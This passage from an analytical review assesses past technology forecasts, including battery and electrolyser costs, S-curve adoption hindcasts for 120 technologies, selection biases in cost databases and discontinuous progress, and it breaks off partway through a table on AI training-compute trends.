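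Battery prices after the shortage offer some evidence on whether shocks fade or last. If the shortage had been a temporary departure from a fixed trend line, the price should have returned to that line, reaching about $72 by 2025. A random walk restarted from the 2022 price would have predicted about $91. The actual price was $87. Prices had begun falling quickly again, but after three years they had closed little of the gap to the old line. This is only one episode, and the true trend may have slowed, but here a forecast that started from the latest price would have been more accurate than one that assumed a return to the old line.

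#### Electrolysers

The forecasts for electrolysers are the clearest disappointment. Way and colleagues warned that these were much less certain than their other forecasts because the historical record was short and volatile. When they tested the method on earlier electrolyser data, its forecasts were also not very accurate, though the error ranges were wide enough to cover the misses.

Experts had also expected electrolysis systems to get steadily cheaper. *Water electrolysis*, a review of the technology, describes a survey of 22 people from industry and universities. They put the cost of a PEM system at $1,900 per kilowatt in 2015 and expected it to be $900 in 2030, with a range of $300 to $1,500. They expected the cost of the older alkaline type to fall from $1,100 to $700.

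The IEA estimates that an installed alkaline electrolyser outside China cost about $2,000 per kilowatt in 2023, and a PEM electrolyser nearly $2,500. After adjusting for inflation, the PEM figure is about the same as the experts' estimate of its cost in 2015, and the alkaline figure is higher than theirs. Inflation, expensive borrowing and a better understanding of what real projects involve had all pushed estimates up.

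Low deployment explains only part of this. Many planned hydrogen projects never went ahead, and under Wright's law costs fall more slowly when less is produced, so the lack of a boom does not by itself disprove a forecast that was conditional on one. But the world's installed capacity grew from about 0.3 gigawatts in 2020 to about 1.4 gigawatts in 2023, which is more than two doublings. An experience curve predicts a noticeable fall in cost over that much growth, yet costs outside China rose.

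Part of the disagreement is about what an electrolyser costs. The stack, where the water is split, accounts for only a fraction of the cost of a working plant, which also includes power electronics, pipes, engineering and construction. Chinese equipment is much cheaper than Western equipment, so the world average price can fall simply because more of the machines are Chinese. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of electrolysers, criticises the common practice of fitting one global cost curve despite these differences. It found that different reasonable ways of dividing up the costs gave materially different forecasts, even with the same learning rate. The criticism applies to Way and colleagues, who used a single curve for PEM electrolysers, though they had themselves said that how to group technologies, types and regions was perhaps the most useful subject for further work.

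The error in the electrolyser forecast does not necessarily invalidate the conclusion about the whole energy system. Electricity makes up about 60% of the cost of hydrogen made by electrolysis, so even if electrolysers cost twice as much as expected, the hydrogen would cost at most 40% more. But electrolysers were the only one of the four technologies with a short and erratic record, and their forecast has been the least accurate.

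### How many outcomes is this?

Solar power accounts for most of the forecasts in this section, so they are not independent tests. The 2010 article in *Nature*, the household forecast, the module forecast, the contest with experts, the 2,905 model projections and the 2020 forecasts all include it. If solar costs had stopped falling in 2011, the trend line would have done worse in nearly all of these comparisons. Counting each technology once leaves solar, wind, batteries, electrolysers and nuclear power. Even those five share the same decade, many of the same subsidies, and the same shortages in 2021 and 2022.

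Solar was also already a famous success when forecasters chose it. Farmer and Lafond noted that modules had become more than 2,000 times cheaper since 1956. Way and colleagues chose their four technologies partly because they had strong, well-documented records of progress, and noted that most technologies do not improve much.

The solar forecasts are well known today partly because solar kept getting cheaper. A forecast from the same years for a technology that later stalled would be much harder to find, and the people who made it would have less reason to mention it. This bias in which old forecasts people check is a greater problem than the choice of a technology that had already done well. Past success does not by itself make a technology easier to forecast. Solar could have slowed down after 2013, and a run of unusually good years is often followed by more ordinary ones.

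## Adoption curves of 120 technologies forecast from their early years

The forecasts discussed so far were of technology costs. Wagenvoort and colleagues tested forecasts of adoption, or how widely a technology spreads. Their data include the length of American railways, the number of liver transplants and the share of American homes with a dishwasher. A technology's cost can fall at a similar percentage rate for decades, but its adoption has to slow once most potential users have it. A forecaster of adoption therefore has to estimate where growth will stop as well as how fast it is now.

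Their working paper appeared in August 2026. Wagenvoort (2026) presents another version of the study, with detailed error tables, in the Oxford doctoral thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves*, and investigates why earlier forecasts of this kind were so often too low.

### Three curves that level off

Adoption often follows an S-curve, with slow growth at first, then fast growth, then a plateau. Three formulas for such curves differ in how growth slows as adoption Y approaches its ceiling L. Here the growth rate is the yearly change in the logarithm of adoption, and k sets the speed:

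| Curve | Growth rate |
|---|---|
| Logistic | k × (1 − Y/L) |
| Bertalanffy–Richards | k × (1 − (Y/L)^β) |
| Gompertz | k × ln(L/Y) |

The constant β sets how asymmetric the curve is. With β = 1, the Bertalanffy–Richards curve is the logistic curve, which is symmetric, so adoption takes as long to climb from 10% to 50% of the ceiling as from 50% to 90%. With a smaller β, the climb from 50% to 90% takes longer than the climb from 10% to 50%. Wagenvoort and colleagues use β = 2/3 for every technology, which makes the curve only slightly asymmetric. The next table compares the three curves when each takes about 15 years to get from 10% to 90%.

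| | Logistic | Bertalanffy–Richards (β = 2/3) | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate at 1% of the ceiling | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| At 5% | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| At 10% | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| At 50% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| At 90% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Years from 10% to 50% | 7.3 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| Years from 50% to 90% | 7.3 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Level at which most is added per year | 50% | 46% | 37% |

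Early growth on the first two curves is almost constant, so it looks exponential. On a Gompertz curve, growth slows from the very beginning.

### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

Suppose a product has 5 million users and has been following a logistic curve with k = 0.30. The table shows its past and future users, in millions, for two possible ceilings and for exponential growth without one.

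| | Ceiling of 100 million | Ceiling of 1 billion | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years ago | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Today | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| In ten years | 51 | 92 | 100 |
| In twenty years | 96 | 670 | 2,017 |

The three histories differ by about 5%, but the forecasts for twenty years ahead differ by a factor of 21. Real data are far too noisy to show a difference that small. Wagenvoort estimates that when a typical technology is at 5% of its ceiling, its adoption in a given year is about 28% above or below the underlying curve.

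The resulting errors are mostly underestimates of the ceiling. Wagenvoort simulated 10,000 logistic curves with known ceilings, added a little noise, and fitted each one using only its early part. When the data stopped at 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate was about 40% of that ceiling. The bias shrank as the data covered more of the curve, but some remained until they covered 30% to 40% of it. Estimates of the growth rate were roughly right throughout, because the slope of the early data is enough to determine that rate.

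That simulation used a fitting method that matched the noise. A more common method, non-linear least squares, had a smaller median bias on the same data, and its typical estimate was 70% of the true ceiling. However, the middle half of its estimates ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to 20 times it. Estimated ceilings were also too low with Gompertz curves and with other kinds of noise. Wagenvoort suggests that this bias partly explains why forecasters kept underestimating solar power and electric cars.

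If the bias is predictable, a forecaster can correct for it. Wagenvoort does this by simulating many curves with the estimated growth rate and noise, measuring how far the fits fall short of the known ceilings, and scaling up the estimate from the real data to match. For solar power, the corrected forecast is about 9,000 gigawatts of installed capacity by 2030, up from about 1,850 in 2024. But the solar data are about five times as noisy as the main simulations, and the correction works less well with that much noise.

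### Borrowing from other technologies

For the main study, Wagenvoort and colleagues used Bayesian inference to consider many possible ceilings instead of choosing a single best one. This method starts with a prior, a spread of values that seem plausible before looking at the technology's own data, and then gives more weight to the values that fit those data. Their prior for the ceiling is very wide and the same for every technology. It peaks at 36 times the latest level of adoption, but allows anything from just above that level to several hundred times it.

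For each forecast, a computer draws 10,000 combinations of ceiling, speed, timing and noise that are compatible with the prior and the data, and simulates a future path from each. The median of the paths in a given year is the point forecast, and their spread gives the range.

Each forecast draws on the full histories of other technologies, which guided the choice of plausible growth rates and noise levels for the prior and supplied two constants that every forecast shares. The constants are the asymmetry, β = 2/3, and the fraction of each year's shock that carries over into the next, 0.8. The hindcasts are therefore not completely out of sample, because each technology's later history slightly influenced its own forecast. Wagenvoort and colleagues think the effect is minor, since they did not tune either constant to a particular technology.

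The evidence that all technologies share the same asymmetry is rather weak. When Wagenvoort estimated β separately for each technology, the median was 1.28, and just over half the technologies grew fastest after the halfway point. Short, noisy series would scatter the estimates even if every technology had the same β, but simulated technologies with β = 2/3 did not reproduce the full scatter (p = 0.0006). Those with β = 1.28 came closer (p = 0.16), and β = 2/3 matched best only when Wagenvoort left out the largest estimates. However, the forecasts are about equally good for any β between roughly 0.5 and 1.

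Wagenvoort and colleagues also rescaled every series to the same ceiling, speed and date, and found that a single curve then explains 93% of the variance. They fitted this curve in hindsight, to series they had selected because they level off, so the result is weak evidence about forecasting.

### How large the errors were

The hindcasts start when a technology has reached 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of its eventual ceiling. Each hindcast requires at least five earlier observations. At the 5% stage, 68 of the 120 technologies have that many, and at 50% all of them do. The next table gives the thesis's median log errors, averaged over all later stages of adoption and converted to factors.

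| Adoption when the forecast starts | Bertalanffy–Richards | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The paper's main claim is that forecasts made at 5% adoption are typically accurate to within a factor of two, even decades ahead. The thesis makes the same claim, but its error tables don't support it. Bertalanffy–Richards forecasts made at 5% were typically off by a factor of 1.5 when adoption reached 10%, 2.5 at 25%, 2.8 at 50% and 2.4 at the ceiling.

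The headline probably comes from reading a log error of 1.0 as an error of 100%. The thesis uses natural logarithms, so an error of 1.0 means a factor of 2.7. The working paper's solar forecast differs somewhat from the thesis's, so its errors may differ a little too. On the thesis's figures, "within a factor of three" would be a safer summary, though it would describe only the better half of the forecasts.

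These forecasts were still much more accurate than assuming no change. A forecast that adoption would stay at 5% of its ceiling would be too low by a factor of ten once adoption reached 50%. Some of the forecasts also extended as far as a century ahead.

A real forecaster also doesn't know when a technology has reached 5% of its ceiling. The test can start there only because the ceiling is known in hindsight. Wagenvoort's 90% range for solar power's current stage is 0.3% to 14% of its ceiling, so it isn't clear which row of the table applies.

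#### The margin over the other curves

The Bertalanffy–Richards curve was slightly more accurate than the logistic curve at every starting stage. The Gompertz curve had smaller errors at three of the four stages, which Wagenvoort attributes to a large downward bias that happens to cancel other errors. That may be right for Gompertz forecasts from 10%, which were typically 28% too low, but it is less convincing for later ones. From 25%, the Gompertz and Bertalanffy–Richards forecasts had biases of similar size in opposite directions. From 50%, both were too high, the Gompertz forecasts by about 13% and the Bertalanffy–Richards forecasts by about 35%.

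The case for the Bertalanffy–Richards curve is stronger for very early forecasts. From 5%, the median Gompertz forecast was about half the actual level, while the Bertalanffy–Richards forecasts had little overall bias. The project's preferred curve has also changed. In an earlier Santa Fe seminar, when the collection had 47 technologies, Farmer used the Gompertz curve to argue that their S-curves had a universal shape.

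The wide prior may cause some of the late errors. When a technology is at half its ceiling, the true ceiling is twice the latest level, but the prior peaks at 36 times that level. The wide prior probably also explains the odd result that forecasts of the final level were more accurate when made at 5% of the ceiling than at 10% or 25%. Wagenvoort found that adjusting the prior to a technology's apparent stage reduced the errors considerably.

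#### Ranges that were too narrow

The original ranges were overconfident, mainly because adoption rose above them too often. Wagenvoort measured this by comparing how often outcomes fell below each percentile of the forecast with how often they should have. In forecasts from 5%, the largest gap was 30 percentage points.

Wagenvoort and colleagues therefore widened the ranges by an amount that depends on the technology's estimated stage. They left the median unchanged and stretched the upper half of the range more than the lower half. For a technology at 5%, a forecast of 100 with a range of 33 to 300 would now have a range of about 22 to 830.

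| Adoption when the forecast starts | Largest gap before widening | Largest gap after widening |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 points | 14 points |
| 10% | 22 points | 10 points |
| 25% | 22 points | 14 points |
| 50% | 17 points | 12 points |

With so few technologies, gaps of 10 to 14 points could be mostly chance, so the widened ranges are roughly calibrated as far as we can tell from this sample. The amount of widening barely changed when Wagenvoort recalculated it leaving out one technology at a time.

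Simulated technologies that followed the model exactly needed almost no widening, so real technologies depart from the model in ways that its noise term doesn't capture. The widening uses past errors to compensate, much as Farmer and Lafond's θ of 0.63 did for costs, and it is likewise less reliable for technologies unlike those in the sample.

### Only completed curves

The 120 technologies came from a collection of 1,362 series, many of them duplicates. Each series needed at least ten observations, including five from before it reached 35% of its estimated ceiling, and it had to have passed 80% of that ceiling. The last rule removed 290 series. Wagenvoort also removed carbon capture, satellite launches, high-speed rail and lithium-ion batteries, among others, because their growth showed no clear sign of levelling off.

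These rules are reasonable because a hindcast needs a known outcome. But the resulting error rates describe technologies that completed an S-curve, and a forecaster looking at a young technology doesn't know whether it will. A product that attracted a few users and then vanished would rarely have left ten years of data. The sources also mostly record successes, as do the cost databases.

A technology that stalled at a low level can still qualify if it stalled smoothly, because the rules compare adoption with the technology's own ceiling, not with what people had hoped for. Nuclear power, for example, levelled off at about 4.5% of the world's useful energy (the energy left after conversion losses), and its series from 1965 to 2002 is among the 120. Yet the thesis also discusses nuclear power separately as an "exogenous disruption", in which accidents and new regulations abruptly slowed its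 growth. That may be accurate, but it isn't a reason to discount the forecast's error, because most stalls have some outside cause and someone who relied on the trend in the 1970s would have been just as wrong whatever the cause.

Other parts of the cleaning also made the test easier:

- Wagenvoort deleted the years in which a technology was in decline. A forecast for telegraphs or sailing ships could therefore not lose marks for missing their collapse.
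- Some wartime figures were left out, including three years of American bauxite production. A forecaster in 1938 could not have left out the war.
- Series with sudden jumps or persistent fluctuations were dropped because the model assumes smooth growth.

Restoring 34 of the series that Wagenvoort had removed by judgement gave similar errors, which suggests that removing them had little effect on the results. This check doesn't test the complete-curve rule, because these series had already passed it.

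The rule may also be why newer technologies in the sample spread faster than older ones. A technology introduced in 1995 could be included only if it had nearly finished spreading by now. Slower ones from the same year are still growing and so are missing, as Wagenvoort and colleagues acknowledge.

Even a mature technology can outgrow its forecast if its market keeps expanding. In 30-year hindcasts, gas and hydropower rose above their widened forecast ranges. Their shares of useful energy had changed little, but total energy demand kept growing by about 2% a year. Letting the ceiling grow at that rate fixed both forecasts, although the rate came from data that included the test period.

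### Solar power in 2050

Wagenvoort and colleagues' median forecast is that solar panels will supply about 85 petawatt-hours (PWh) a year by 2050. Their 90% range runs from 18 to 290 PWh, a 16-fold difference. The world generated 31 PWh of electricity from all sources in 2024.

The range is so wide because solar growth still looks almost exponential, which leaves the ceiling nearly unknown. Small differences in growth also compound over 26 years. Starting from about 1.9 PWh in 2024, the three figures require these average growth rates:

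| Solar supply in 2050 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 18 PWh | 9% |
| 85 PWh | 16% |
| 290 PWh | 21% |

All three are well below the recent rate of about 30% a year, so even the top of the range assumes a marked slowdown.

The upper end depends heavily on details of the method. The thesis gives a range of 13 to 470 PWh with a median of about 80. Its median is nearly the same as in the other version, but its upper end is 1.6 times as high. The model also leaves out demand. The median is about equal to all the useful energy the world consumes today, and 290 PWh is more than three times that. Someone who doubts that energy use could grow so much has a good reason to discount the top of the range, but that reason doesn't come from the adoption data.

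The lower end is more informative. According to Wagenvoort, it is more than twice the 7.7 PWh in a typical scenario from the IPCC's latest assessment. For wind, whose growth has already begun to slow, the 90% range is much narrower, at 4 to 17 PWh.

### AI is named but not forecast

Wagenvoort and colleagues name AI as one of the transitions that need forecasting, and say their method could be applied to it. They don't make an AI forecast, and none of the 120 series measures AI. Only ten cover information and communications technology, including telegraphs, telephones, television and internet access.

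The method could be used to forecast quantities such as the number of people or firms using AI, but not how capable AI systems become. Scores on AI tests can also follow an S-curve, but they level off because a test has a maximum score, not because the technology has run out of new users.

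## What the technology databases leave out

The adoption hindcasts could only score technologies that had finished spreading. The cost hindcasts also have gaps, because researchers used whatever series they could find and then removed some. Most of these gaps probably make progress look steadier than it is, but some matter much more than others.

### Technologies that nobody tracked

The Performance Curve Database consists mostly of already published experience curves. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* acknowledges that these are not a representative sample of technologies and that its results may not apply to other technologies. There seems to be no database of comparable costs for all products.

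People are more likely to publish a cost curve for a product that is getting cheaper. Products that fail early are also missing, as they are from the adoption data, because Farmer and Lafond's method needs at least seven years of data. Six years give the five yearly changes needed to estimate a trend, and the seventh is needed to check the forecast.

Nagy and colleagues argued that including many independent datasets makes any biases more likely to be random than systematic. This argument works well for errors like a misread price, which could be too high or too low, but not for a preference for successful products, because adding more series chosen in the same way repeats the bias.

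This objection holds, but how much it matters depends on the forecast. Solar modules had more than 30 years of cost data by 2013, so it was fairly reasonable to compare them with other technologies that had survived. For a product with only six years of data, the measured errors probably understate the real ones, because many products at that stage will never reach a database.

### The 13 technologies that did not improve enough

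Farmer and Lafond tested 66 technologies for a fall in cost, and 53 showed one that was significant at the 10% level. If none of the 66 had really been improving, about seven would have passed the test by chance, so most of the trends were real.

The 13 technologies that failed the test were nuclear electricity, crude oil, motor gasoline, Brazilian ethanol, gas-fired power, onshore gas pipelines, American corn, refined cane sugar, gas ranges, magnesium and three industrial chemicals. But the test used each technology's full series, including years that a forecaster working partway through the series could not have seen.

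Suppose a technology's log cost falls by 0.05 a year for ten years, then rises by 0.05 a year for ten. A forecaster who extrapolates the trend in year 10 would predict that the cost in year 20 will be 61% of its year-10 level. It rises to 165% of that level, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.7. But the average change over the full 20 years is zero, so the test removes this technology and its forecast errors, while keeping a technology whose cost fell for all 20 years.

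The filter therefore tends to exclude cases where a cost stopped falling. Even without those cases, costs tended to be higher than forecasts made more than eleven years ahead, so the true shortfall in progress is probably larger than measured. A test that used only the data available at each forecast date would avoid this problem.

The effect on the overall size of the errors may still be modest. Nuclear electricity had an average drift of +0.13, so a trend forecast would often have predicted further increases. Refined cane sugar was among the easiest technologies to forecast in the earlier comparison by Nagy and colleagues, which did not require a product to have improved. Each technology's errors are also divided by its own volatility before they are pooled, so adding a volatile technology does not automatically raise the pooled errors.

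The filter is a bigger problem for the apparent link between speed and volatility. The test divides the average yearly change by its standard error, so a technology can fail because its cost falls slowly or because its cost fluctuates a lot. Brazilian ethanol got cheaper by about 5% a year, faster than several technologies that passed, but its cost fluctuated too much for the fall to be statistically significant. The last column of the table uses the line Farmer and Lafond fitted to the 53 technologies they kept, K = 0.02 + 0.76|µ|.

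| Technology removed | Drift µ | Actual volatility K | Volatility predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear electricity | +0.13 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Brazilian ethanol | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Corn (US) | −0.02 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Gas-fired power | −0.04 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Onshore gas pipelines | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Crude oil | +0.01 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

All 13 of the removed technologies were more volatile than the line predicts. Using the line to estimate a new technology's volatility will therefore tend to make the error range too narrow, especially if the technology is improving slowly.

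### Trends that changed after the data ended

Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the 53 technologies but only 42% of the 6,391 forecasts, because most of their series are short. Without the two long series for primary aluminium and primary magnesium, their share of the forecasts falls to 27%. They therefore affect the overall errors less than the number of technologies suggests.

The larger problem is that the plastics data end before the oil shock. They come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. Most plastics are made from oil and gas, so the hindcasts for those plastics don't test how accurate the forecasts would have been during the shock.

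Suppose a shock like that quadrupled the price of oil-based raw materials that make up a third of a plastic's cost. The total cost would double, giving an otherwise perfect forecast a log error of 0.69. For a technology with the median volatility of 0.07, and a trend estimated from five yearly changes, that error is about nine standard deviations for a one-year forecast but only 1.4 for a ten-year forecast, because the ten-year range is much wider. Leaving out the oil shock therefore casts serious doubt on the short-range error bars, but much less on the long-range ones.

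Even without a shock, the cost declines could have slowed gradually. Farmer and Lafond note that coal costs about as much after inflation as it did in 1890, and that oil and gas also have no long-term downward trend. As processing gets cheaper, a raw material that doesn't get cheaper becomes a larger share of the total cost. If a chemical costs $80 to process and $20 in raw materials, and only the processing cost falls, by 10% a year, the total after ten years is $48. Extending the trend of the previous five years gives a forecast of $12 for year 30, but the actual cost is $23, because the raw materials still cost $20.

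Something similar happened to coal-fired electricity. Farmer and Lafond cite research showing that the cost of building coal plants fell for decades, then began rising around 1980. Extending the 1972 series to the present would test whether chemicals followed the same path, and would be one of the most useful additions to this literature.

Later figures exist for some computer hardware. Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* describes several trends that slowed, using sources that include the Performance Curve Database. DRAM chip capacity quadrupled every three years for two decades, growing about 59% a year. From 1998 it doubled every two years, or about 41% a year, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once, or about 19% a year. Processor clock speeds stopped improving exponentially in 2004, but the number of transistors per chip kept growing at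 the old rate and computations per dollar stayed on trend.

Hard drives had been getting cheaper for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose and then stayed comparatively flat. In Farmer and Lafond's data, prices had been falling by 44% a year. If they had then stayed exactly flat for two years, a forecast based on the full hard-drive series would have missed by about two standard deviations, just inside the 95% range.

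### Better products, and prices that are not costs

A series of unit costs means little if the unit changes. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is a nearly constant unit, though Farmer and Lafond point out that making coal and nuclear plants cleaner and safer has raised their costs. Television sets are a harder case because their picture quality improved so much. Economists can adjust for quality if they have extra data on each product's features, but Farmer and Lafond judged that this would take too much work. Dropping every questionable series would have left them with little data.

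Leaving quality out of the data does fairly little harm to forecasts if quality improves steadily. If the price of a television falls by 7% a year, and would fall by 10% if its quality stayed the same, both trends are exponential and a forecaster can extend either. But if manufacturers switch from cutting the price to improving the product, the price levels off even though buyers keep getting more for their money, and the hindcast records a slowdown that did not happen.

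Some of the series also contain selling prices instead of production costs. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* notes that the two can fall at different rates when a company sets prices strategically. For example, it might sell below cost to win customers, then raise its profit margin once competitors have left.

Farmer and Lafond think better measurements would very likely improve the forecasts, so their results should understate how accurate such forecasts can be. That is reasonable for the raw errors but less clear for the pooled results, which divide each error by the technology's volatility.

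A mistake in one year's recorded cost makes one yearly change too large and the next too small, which raises the measured volatility. Unlike real shocks, these mistakes do not accumulate. For a ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes, the random-walk formula estimates the variance of the forecast error as 30 times the variance of the yearly changes. But recording mistakes add only seven times as much variance to the forecast error as they add to the yearly changes. Noisy records therefore make forecast errors look small relative to volatility. Cleaner data could make the forecasts more accurate but also make the formula appear to underestimate their errors.

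### Thousands of forecasts, far fewer tests

After Farmer and Lafond removed near-duplicates, their list still had two series for low-density polyethylene and two for aluminium. It also had products from the same supply chain, such as ethylene and the polyethylene made from it, and vinyl chloride and the PVC made from it.

Farmer and Lafond's three main checks answer different objections:

| Check | What it tests | What it leaves open |
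|---|---|---|
| Removing a random half of the technologies | Whether a few unusual technologies produce the result | Technologies missing from the 53, and the large share of chemicals, which most random halves preserve |
| Giving every technology equal weight | Whether milk and other long series dominate | The large share of chemicals, whose weight rises from 42% to 74% |
| Simulating the whole dataset and its forecasts | Whether overlapping forecasts exaggerate the evidence | Shocks shared between technologies |

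The checks handle overlapping forecasts and dominant series well, but none of them can test how accurate forecasts would have been for technologies that never entered the sample, or for chemicals after 1972.

Shocks that affect many technologies at once could greatly reduce the amount of evidence in the hindcasts. If the errors for the 39 chemicals and metals had a correlation of 0.2 with each other, their average would be about as informative as the average of 39/(1 + 38 × 0.2) = 4.5 independent errors. The average squared error would be about as informative as one from 15 independent technologies, because for normally distributed errors the correlation between the squares is only 0.2², or 0.04. So the hindcasts are better evidence about how large forecast errors are than about whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low.

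### Progress in steps

The cost databases mostly record yearly averages across many producers, which can hide sudden improvements. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, instead followed the best product on the market. They collected 804 yearly observations on 25 technologies for lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. They measured each technology by the main feature on which products competed, such as lumens per watt for lamps.

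The step-and-wait model assumes that a technology's performance stays flat for a while, then jumps. It uses the technology's own history and data on the other technologies to estimate when the next jump will come and how large it will be. The typical wait ranged from about 1.25 years for magnetic storage to almost 20 years for incandescent lamps. The jumps for incandescent lamps were also small, at about 12%.

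To test the model, Sood and colleagues held back the last five years of each series and forecast them with several methods. All the forecasts started from the last known performance. In one version, the models could also use information such as when a technology was introduced and how many others it competed with. The table shows the median log error, averaged over the five years.

| Method | Error without extra information | As a factor | Error with extra information |
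|---|---|---|---|
| Step-and-wait | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.24 | 1.27 | – |
| Logistic curve | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| Gompertz curve | 0.31 | 1.36 | 0.32 |
| Exponential (Moore's law) | 0.45 | 1.57 | 0.30 |

The exponential forecast did worse than a forecast of no progress. Of the results here, this is the strongest evidence against extending trend lines. The cost hindcasts would not have revealed it because they were not compared with a no-change forecast.

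But the test put the exponential forecast at a disadvantage. Its growth rate came from the technology's whole history, which for some technologies went back more than a century, so it could not adjust when progress slowed. The best performance so far also cannot decline and often stays the same for years, so a test of only five years favours a no-change forecast. Over twenty years, a no-change forecast would do badly for any technology that kept improving.

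The step-and-wait model's advantage is also less certain than it looks in the table. When Sood and colleagues measured errors as a percentage of the logged performance and gave the models the extra information, the step-and-wait model tied with the exponential, logistic and Gompertz models. Each technology also had only one test period, and all the periods fell around 2005 to 2009, so a general slowdown in those years could have affected many of the results.

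Their study is good evidence that a smooth curve can be a poor guide to the best available product over the next few years. It does not contradict the finding that average costs follow a random walk fairly well over longer periods, because many small and large improvements by different producers can average out to a smooth decline.

### Progress that speeds up

A database that follows one technology at a time also misses what happens when a new technology replaces an old one. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) instead tracks what the best technology of the day could do. Its storage data, for example, run from punch cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks. Its six measures cover the performance and cost of storing, sending and processing information, and five go back to the nineteenth century.

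If progress is exponential, the time it takes to double stays constant. They tested this with a more flexible formula for performance y in year t:

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

The constants α and β set the level and speed, and λ determines the shape. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by about 0.69 × |λ| years every year. With λ = −0.1, a doubling time of two years would fall to about 1.3 years after a decade.

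λ was negative for all six measures, and they could reject a constant doubling time in every case. An exponential fitted to the earlier part of such a record would have predicted too little progress, which is the opposite of the shortfall in the long-range cost forecasts.

This doesn't justify extending the accelerating curve. In the example above, the doubling time would reach zero after about 29 years and performance would become infinite, which is physically impossible. A pair of exponentials, with a single switch to a faster rate, fitted about as well, so the data don't show which is right, even though the two forecasts diverge widely. Nagy and colleagues also fitted all of these formulas to the complete records, and warned that such fits may not predict well.

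Acceleration over a century may hardly matter for a ten-year forecast, because a curve looks nearly straight over a short enough distance. Farmer and Lafond cite this work and suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for periods of 50 years or less.

### Jumps worth a century of progress

The research group AI Impacts looked for abrupt technological changes in history. Its staff collected around ninety suggestions, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, and eventually studied 38 trends. They measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 210 in a single year, the jump would be worth 210/2 − 1 = 104 years.

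*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that clearly put a trend more than 100 years ahead of its earlier pace, including the first nuclear weapons, a superconductor discovered in 1987 and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919. AI Impacts (2015) calculates that the flight equalled 351 years of progress, at the earlier rate, in how fast a military payload could cross the ocean. Aeroplanes had been getting faster gradually, but they didn't count towards this record until they could fly across the ocean, so years of improvement showed up in it at once.

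Of the 38 trends, 32% had at least one large, clear jump. These jumps accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress, but they occurred only about once per thousand years of data. Taken at face value, that rate implies about a 1% chance of a jump during a ten-year forecast.

The 32% is too high for technology in general because people suggested these cases for being abrupt, and Grace says it can at best give an upper bound. But the threshold for counting a jump is also much too high for most forecasters. It is measured in years of progress at the usual rate, which makes slow trends look more prone to jumps than fast ones. A sudden threefold fall in solar module prices would ruin a short-range forecast, but it would equal only 11 years of progress. If a technology improved as fast as transistor costs did, even a 100-fold jump would equal less than ten years.

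Whether a trend shows jumps also depends on what it measures. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times more powerful per kilogram than earlier explosives, but Grace found no clear sign that they produced explosions more cheaply, though the cost estimates were very uncertain. The 16 trends that measured a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress, including unclear ones, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Cost trends may therefore really be smoother than trends in a single feature, and selection may not explain all of the smoothness in the cost databases. The survey's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no substantial jumps.

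A jump may also change the rate of progress that follows it. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For instance, the brightest artificial light had been improving by about half a percent a year until around the time of a jump in 1943, then improved by an average of 90% a year for the next 65 years. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who has just seen a large jump should give less weight to data from before it, even though longer estimation windows gave smaller errors in the cost hindcasts.

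## Trends in AI training compute and prices

The cost databases contain no series for AI models, but forecasters have drawn similar trend lines for the computation used to train models, the price of AI chips and the price of using a trained model. The best-known line dates from 2018, and the trend it described ended almost immediately.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. AI companies rarely publish it, so outsiders usually estimate it from the hardware. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Each chip can perform about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so all 25,000 chips running at full speed for 95 days would perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. But chips spend much of a training run waiting for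 data. If they averaged a third of full speed, the total was about 2 × 10²⁵, which matches the estimate in *Slowdown After 2028*, a forecast of AI computing.

### A doubling every 3.4 months

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing nearly twelvefold a year. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go in 2017, used more than 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image recogniser from 2012. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given only a sevenfold increase. OpenAI thought it worth preparing for the trend to continue, but did not promise that it would.

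The table extends the trend from AlphaGo Zero, which took roughly 1.6 × 10²³ operations to train. The figure for xAI's model Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models.

| Released | Model | Operations used | Trend line | Line too high by a factor of | Model behind the line by | No-growth forecast too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 8.9 × 10²⁵ | 290 | 2.3 years | 1.9 |
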